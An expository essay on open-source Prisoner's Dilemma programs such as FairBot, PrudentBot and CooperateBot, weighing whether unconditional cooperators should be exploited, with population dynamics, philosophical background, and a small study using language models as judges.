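The nine strategies in Glass, each a short text in English, included an unconditional cooperator. They played a game in which one side either shares an endowment equally or takes all of it. Claude Opus 4.6 read both texts and decided what the first strategy would do to the second. Every pair played in both roles, and the combined payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma.

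| Strategy | Shares with | Treatment of the unconditional cooperator | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mirror** | Anyone who would share with it | Shares | 59.06 |
| **Cooperation coalition** | Cooperators, unless they are too generous to others | Takes | 59.01 |
| **Chivalry** | Anyone who would share with an unconditional cooperator | Shares | 57.65 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | Strategies with a norm of reciprocity | Takes | 56.30 |
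| **Anti-exploiter** | Strategies that seem cooperative or kind | Shares | 55.62 |
| **Universalizability** | Strategies whose copies would cooperate with each other | Shares | 55.62 |
| **Intelligence** | Strategies whose decisions depend on the recipient | Takes | 52.86 |
| **Generous** | Everyone | Shares | 48.08 |
| **Selfish** | No one | Takes | 40.43 |

Four of the other eight strategies took from Generous. Mirror follows FairBot's rule without the proofs. The coalition, like PrudentBot, cooperates with Mirror and exploits unconditional cooperators. Mirror finished just ahead of the coalition. The coalition took from five strategies that Mirror shared with, gaining 0.68 from each. In response, Chivalry, which protects unconditional cooperators, refused to share with the coalition, and the loss of 3.43 from this one refusal cancelled the whole gain.

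That result depends on the payoffs. Here, a player gains about five times as much from receiving a share as it loses by giving one. Glass also modelled populations in which strategies with higher payoffs become much more common. About 80% of random starting mixtures led to a population of Mirror, the coalition and the conditional cooperator, in which Generous had nearly died out. The other 20% led to a population in which Chivalry protected Generous. This second outcome is stable only if the ratio of gain to loss is above four. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the ratio is two, so Chivalry could not protect Generous for long among these nine strategies.

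The language models in this study were judges, not players, and the nine texts are archetypes, so the results are little evidence of how many people would choose to exploit a cooperator. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on more than 96% of the 81 decisions. All three judged that Mirror would share with its own copy, but Mirror's text equally allows both copies to take, and there is no proof search to settle the matter. Mirror's cooperation with its copy, and therefore part of its lead, depends on how the judges interpreted its text.

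## Whether unconditional cooperators should be exploited

When PrudentBot exploits a CooperateBot instead of cooperating with it, PrudentBot gains 1 point and CooperateBot loses 2. The main argument for exploiting CooperateBots anyway is that defectors survive by exploiting them, so a population may be better off if something keeps them rare. This argument holds only in some populations. Designers who want to protect unconditional cooperators can instead write programs that refuse to cooperate with exploiters.

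### Three standards for a desirable design

People who call a design socially desirable may mean that it produces a high total payoff, protects naive parties, or deters defectors. If the share of each program in a population stays fixed, exploiting CooperateBots lowers the total payoff and protects naive parties less, and it makes no difference to how well defectors are deterred.

A match between FairBot and CooperateBot yields 4 points in total, while a match between PrudentBot and CooperateBot yields 3. Suppose a share c of a population are CooperateBots and the rest are FairBots. Everyone then earns 2. If PrudentBots replace all the FairBots, the average payoff falls to 2 − c(1 − c). With c = 0.1, the average is 1.91, but the PrudentBots earn 2.1 each and the CooperateBots only 0.2.

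A DefectBot earns 1 from either a FairBot or a PrudentBot, so replacing FairBots with PrudentBots does not directly deter DefectBots. But a DefectBot earns 3 from every CooperateBot, so PrudentBots can deter defectors only by making CooperateBots rarer.

Once the shares can change, exploitation can be better on all three counts. If each level of modal depth lowers a program's payoff by 0.1, every program earns 1.9 in the cooperative equilibrium with PrudentBots and 1.8 in the one without them. CooperateBots also meet exploiters in 5% of their matches in the first equilibrium, compared with 10% in the second, where DefectBots exploit them.

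CooperateBots make up 10% of the equilibrium with PrudentBots, instead of 40%. Whether this is harmful depends on why people submit CooperateBot. If they can easily switch, the lower share only means that more of them chose another program. But one entrant in the 2013 tournament submitted a CooperateBot because they didn't know enough Scheme to write anything more complex. People in that position can't switch, so they keep losing points to exploiters.

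Biologists have studied a similar arrangement, in which selfish individuals punish other selfish individuals and so leave more cooperators for themselves to exploit. In Scientific American's *Why it Pays for Cheaters to Punish Other Cheaters*, the biologist David Sloan Wilson acknowledges that the resulting mix of cheaters and cooperators isn't guaranteed to be the best one. He expects competition between groups to solve this.

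The same is true of the equilibrium with PrudentBots. With the same complexity cost, a population of 40% CooperateBots and 60% FairBots would earn 1.94 on average instead of 1.9, and no program would gain by switching to DefectBot. This population is not an equilibrium, because each FairBot would gain 0.1 by switching to CooperateBot. PrudentBots remove that incentive, but a rule that fixed the shares would do so with a smaller loss in average payoff.

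### Exploiting bad play

The game theorist Ken Binmore argued in 1987 that rational players should be able to exploit their opponents' mistakes. In a passage that Barasz and colleagues quote, he describes a bridge expert who usually loses but explains that he played correctly and would have won if his opponents had played correctly too. Binmore thought that players who follow a theory of rational play that assumes equally rational opponents risk losing in the same way.

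Binmore also considered cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma irrational, so he would not have approved of FairBot cooperating with its own copies. PrudentBot's designers accept his view of exploitation but reject his view of cooperation, so they need another reason to call CooperateBot's play bad.

One possible test of whether a program is a mistake is whether a different program would have earned more. Against FairBot, no program earns more than the 2 points that CooperateBot gets, so in a population of FairBots, CooperateBot becomes a mistake only once another program exploits it. That mistake cannot justify the exploitation, because the exploiter's presence creates it. If DefectBots are already present, though, CooperateBot does worse than FairBot whether or not anyone submits PrudentBot, and Binmore's argument applies.

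Even then, his argument concerns what is rational for one player. A player who exploits a mistake earns 3 instead of 2, but this does not show that others should welcome the exploitation.

### The cold virus

Barasz and colleagues anticipate the objection that FairBot is right to cooperate with a program that cooperates unconditionally. They reply that we too easily think of programs as people. Many situations can be described as a Prisoner's Dilemma against a CooperateBot, and in many of them nobody would hesitate to defect.

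Their example is a person with a cold deciding whether to go out. The person would prefer to stay at home and infect nobody. The virus also has a "choice", because it could mutate and put the person in hospital, where it might cause a full outbreak. Cold viruses are very unlikely to do this. If we count not mutating as cooperation by the virus and going out as cooperation by the person, the person faces a CooperateBot. Yet nobody would infect their friends to repay the virus for not making them sicker.

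Barasz and colleagues admit that the example is facetious, but they make a serious point with it. Many things, from viruses to governments, show signs of pursuing goals. If their alternatives are described broadly enough, almost any of them could count as a CooperateBot in some Prisoner's Dilemma. A duty to cooperate with every unconditional cooperator would therefore have absurd consequences.

The example relies on the facts that a virus does not respond to what its host is going to do and that the host does not care about the virus's welfare. Barasz and colleagues agree that changing either fact could change the answer. If a virus could predict its host's behavior and mutate accordingly, the host might negotiate with it. If the host cared about viruses as much as about friends, the payoffs would no longer form a Prisoner's Dilemma. Barasz and colleagues add that both considerations are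 far more relevant to human beings than to viruses.

Like the virus, a CooperateBot that acts for a person will cooperate whatever its opponent does, so the opponent doesn't have to reward it. But unlike exploiting the virus, exploiting this CooperateBot makes that person lose 2 points.

Suppose a player cares about the other person enough to value each point that person receives as much as w points of their own. Against a cooperator, defecting is worth 3 and cooperating is worth 2 + 2w, so cooperating is better if w is above 1/2. The threshold is the same against a defector, where cooperating is worth 3w and defecting is worth 1 + w. A player who values the other's points at more than half their own is therefore not in a Prisoner's Dilemma, while a player who cares less still prefers to defect.

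Much of the disagreement is about what the payoffs measure. If 3, 2, 1 and 0 already reflect everything the player cares about, they include the harm to the other person, and exploitation remains the better choice. If they measure money or computing time, the player still has to weigh that harm separately. The cold virus example uses the first reading, but the second is usually more accurate when programs trade or compete on people's behalf.

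PrudentBot cannot make this distinction, because it checks only how its opponent behaves. Suppose that a fraction h of the CooperateBots it meets act for people and the rest, like the virus, have no interests that matter. When PrudentBot exploits a CooperateBot, its owner gains 1 point and other people lose 2h points on average. Exploitation therefore raises people's total payoff only if h is below 1/2. To exploit only the CooperateBots that don't act for people, a program would have to determine whom its opponent acts for, which may not be possible from the opponent's source code.

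### Constrained maximizers and reciprocal cooperators

Moral philosophers debated the same choice before anyone designed FairBot. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argued that self-interested people have reason to accept moral constraints. He compared straightforward maximizers, who always do what benefits them most at the time, with constrained maximizers, who cooperate with anyone disposed to cooperate. If people can recognize each other's dispositions, constrained maximizers gain from cooperation that straightforward maximizers miss. FairBot follows roughly the same rule as a constrained maximizer.

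In *Artificial Morality*, the philosopher Peter Danielson sided with Gauthier but wanted to test such principles empirically. He built "moral robots" that outperformed amoral competitors in a tournament of games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. His alternative to the constrained maximizer was the reciprocal cooperator, which cooperates only with those whose cooperation depends on its own. Like PrudentBot, it exploits unconditional cooperators.

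In *Competition among cooperators*, Danielson (2002) tested a conjecture by the economists Rajiv Sethi and E. Somanathan. They had found that many kinds of reciprocal preferences survive evolutionary pressure, and suspected that fewer would survive if these preferences competed with each other.

Danielson simulated this competition in several games. In some simulations, players raced to the "moral high ground", and in others their preferences went through unstable cycles. When he modelled the mechanisms of reciprocity directly, hierarchies formed in which some cooperators exploited others.

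Danielson concluded that cooperation requires reciprocity to reach its best outcome, but that reciprocity alone does not ensure that outcome. He expected societies built around reciprocity to be complex, suboptimal and resistant to change. His simulations show that some cooperators may come to exploit others, but they give no reason to want this.

Gauthier's defenders could also reply that such simulations are irrelevant. Gauthier asked which disposition a rational person would choose, and contractarians like him do not want their theory to depend on which dispositions happen to spread. The reply is weaker if the reciprocal cooperator also earns more, since a rational person would then choose it. PrudentBot earns c more than FairBot when a share c of the population are CooperateBots and complexity is not penalized, so this objection to Gauthier has force as long as there are CooperateBots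 to exploit.

How far an exploiter displaces a more tolerant cooperator can be worked out for CooperateBot, FairBot and PrudentBot. Let c, f and p be the shares of CooperateBots, FairBots and PrudentBots. If complexity is free, replicator dynamics never change the quantity

> p/f + c/(2f).

The PrudentBots eventually eliminate the CooperateBots, so the final ratio of PrudentBots to FairBots is the initial ratio plus half the initial ratio of CooperateBots to FairBots. For example, a population that starts with 20% CooperateBots, 79% FairBots and 1% PrudentBots ends with about 12% PrudentBots and 88% FairBots. The PrudentBots replace the CooperateBots, but the FairBots become more common too. PrudentBots displace FairBots only if something, such as mutation, keeps supplying new CooperateBots.

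Gauthier's critics also cannot favor the reciprocal cooperator on the grounds that constrained maximization is not an equilibrium strategy. That objection holds for FairBot if complexity is penalized, because CooperateBot is then a better reply to it. But it also holds for PrudentBot, because FairBot is then a better reply to PrudentBot than PrudentBot is.

### Programs that punish exploiters

Exploiting CooperateBots becomes less attractive if other programs punish it. TitForTatBot, one of the programs that Duclaux and colleagues studied, punishes it by treating its opponents as they treat CooperateBot. It therefore cooperates with FairBot and defects against PrudentBot. PrudentBot also defects because it finds no proof that TitForTatBot will cooperate, so each earns P.

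Let c be the share of CooperateBots in a population and t the share of TitForTatBots, with FairBots and PrudentBots making up the rest. FairBot earns R from everyone. PrudentBot earns T − R more than that from each CooperateBot and R − P less from each TitForTatBot. Exploitation therefore pays only if

> c(T − R) > t(R − P).

With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, both differences are 1, so the condition is c > t. If 20% of opponents are CooperateBots and 10% are TitForTatBots, PrudentBot earns 2.1 and FairBot earns 2. If the shares are swapped, PrudentBot earns 1.9. This calculation assumes that PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate with each other, which nobody has proved for limited proof searches.

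TitForTatBot's failure to cooperate lowers its payoff. If a share p of the population are PrudentBots, FairBot still earns 2, TitForTatBot earns 2 − p and CooperateBot earns 2 − 2p. PrudentBots therefore reduce the numbers of both TitForTatBots and CooperateBots, but CooperateBots decline faster. As a result, exploitation can be advantageous at first and then lose its advantage.

Suppose a population starts with 20% CooperateBots, 15% TitForTatBots, 1% PrudentBots and 64% FairBots. PrudentBots spread at first because CooperateBots outnumber TitForTatBots. Under replicator dynamics, CooperateBots soon become rarer than TitForTatBots, and PrudentBots then die out. By that time, CooperateBots make up only about 3% of the population and TitForTatBots about 7%, so the punishment eliminates the exploiters too late to protect most CooperateBots. More generally, PrudentBots die out if the initial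 share of TitForTatBots is greater than the share of PrudentBots plus half the share of CooperateBots.

TitForTatBot also has the serious weakness of ignoring how its opponent treats TitForTatBot itself. OBot and Quinn's program from the 2013 tournament would both exploit it, because they cooperate with CooperateBots and defect against every other program.

OBot earns 2 from each CooperateBot, 3 from each TitForTatBot and 1 from each FairBot. In a population of those three programs, it earns more than the others if TitForTatBots outnumber FairBots. The population therefore keeps out both PrudentBot and OBot only if it has at least as many TitForTatBots as CooperateBots, and at least as many FairBots as TitForTatBots. CooperateBots can then make up at most a third of the population, so DefectBot would earn at most 1.67 and is kept out too.

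A designer can remove the weakness by combining FairBot's rule with TitForTatBot's. The new program cooperates with X only if PA proves both that X cooperates with it and that X cooperates with CooperateBot:

> J(X) ↔ □X(J) ∧ □X(CB).

J is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot, so OBot gains nothing from it. J cooperates with CooperateBot, FairBot and its own copies, and defects against PrudentBot. If J replaces TitForTatBot, the population can be half CooperateBots and half J. In that population, PrudentBot and DefectBot would each earn 2, the same as J and CooperateBot.

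J and PrudentBot both have rank 1, but J has a modal depth of only 1 and does not need PA+1. J has to prove only that its opponent cooperates, while PrudentBot has to prove that its opponent defects in another match, which may depend on a proof search failing. So a program that protects unconditional cooperators can be simpler than one that exploits them.

J can still miss some exploiters, because it tests its opponent against one particular CooperateBot. A program that compares text could cooperate with that exact CooperateBot and defect against any other, even one that differs only by an added comment. Like TitForTatBot, J earns 1 from each PrudentBot, while FairBot earns 2. A designer who cares only about their own payoff would therefore choose FairBot over J wherever PrudentBots are present.

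### Why no design is best against every opponent

Whether exploitation pays depends on which programs are present, and no design avoids this. For any program X, someone could write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with everything else. X earns at most 1 against it, while other programs earn at least 2. Luca Anderlini and David Canning had already obtained similar impossibility results for games between Turing machines that can read each other's code.

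Considering only modal agents, which respond only to behavior, rules out that opponent, because it has to recognize X's code. Barasz and colleagues identify three obstacles to finding a best design among modal agents. First, other programs can reward or punish any difference in behavior, as TrollBot does when it rewards programs for cooperating with DefectBot. Second, the best response among modal agents may not be the best among all programs. JustBot, for example, plays exactly like FairBot, so no modal agent can exploit it, but a program that compares text can.

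The third obstacle is that some opponents are too slow for a given agent to predict. WaitFairBot cooperates only if PA+K proves that its opponent will cooperate and if a further condition holds. That condition makes WaitFairBot look like DefectBot to any agent that reasons about the consistency of PA only to a limited depth. Barasz and colleagues state without proof that every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough.

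Assigning truth values at successive levels gives a short proof. WaitFairBot defects at every level up to K, as DefectBot does. A modal agent's move at one level depends only on its opponent's moves at lower levels, so at level K it treats WaitFairBot as it treats DefectBot. If K is large enough, its move has stabilized at defection by then. WaitFairBot cooperates above level K only if the agent cooperates at level K, so it continues to defect, and so does the agent.

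FairBot and PrudentBot both settle on defection against DefectBot at level 1, so K = 1 is enough to stop them from cooperating with WaitFairBot. CooperateBot cooperates at every level, so WaitFairBot cooperates with it. The table shows what each of the four main programs earns against these opponents.

| | Against TitForTatBot | Against JustBot | Against TrollBot | Against WaitFairBot (K = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
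| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **DefectBot** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **PrudentBot** | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

CooperateBot does at least as well as the other three programs against all four opponents. It is a poor choice only because opponents outside this group exploit it. PrudentBot never does better than FairBot against these four, so its advantage depends on playing against programs that cooperate unconditionally.

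Since no design wins everywhere, a designer has to estimate which opponents are likely. One approach is to give shorter programs more weight. This favors exploiting CooperateBot, because it is shorter than TitForTatBot, which has to simulate its opponent against a CooperateBot. But a program's length doesn't reliably predict whether people will submit it. CooperateBot and DefectBot are equally short, yet the 2013 tournament had three CooperateBots and no plain DefectBot.

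Barasz and colleagues leave open whether a weaker notion of an optimal design might work. They suggest studying an agent that cooperates only if some formal system proves that its opponent cooperates with it and is unexploitable. This agent would defect against CooperateBot, TitForTatBot, and any other program that a defector could exploit. It would therefore deter people from submitting exploitable programs more thoroughly than PrudentBot does, since PrudentBot tests only how its opponent treats DefectBot. It would also be harsher on naive parties, because it would defect against every program it could not prove unexploitable, including programs that no one had ever exploited.
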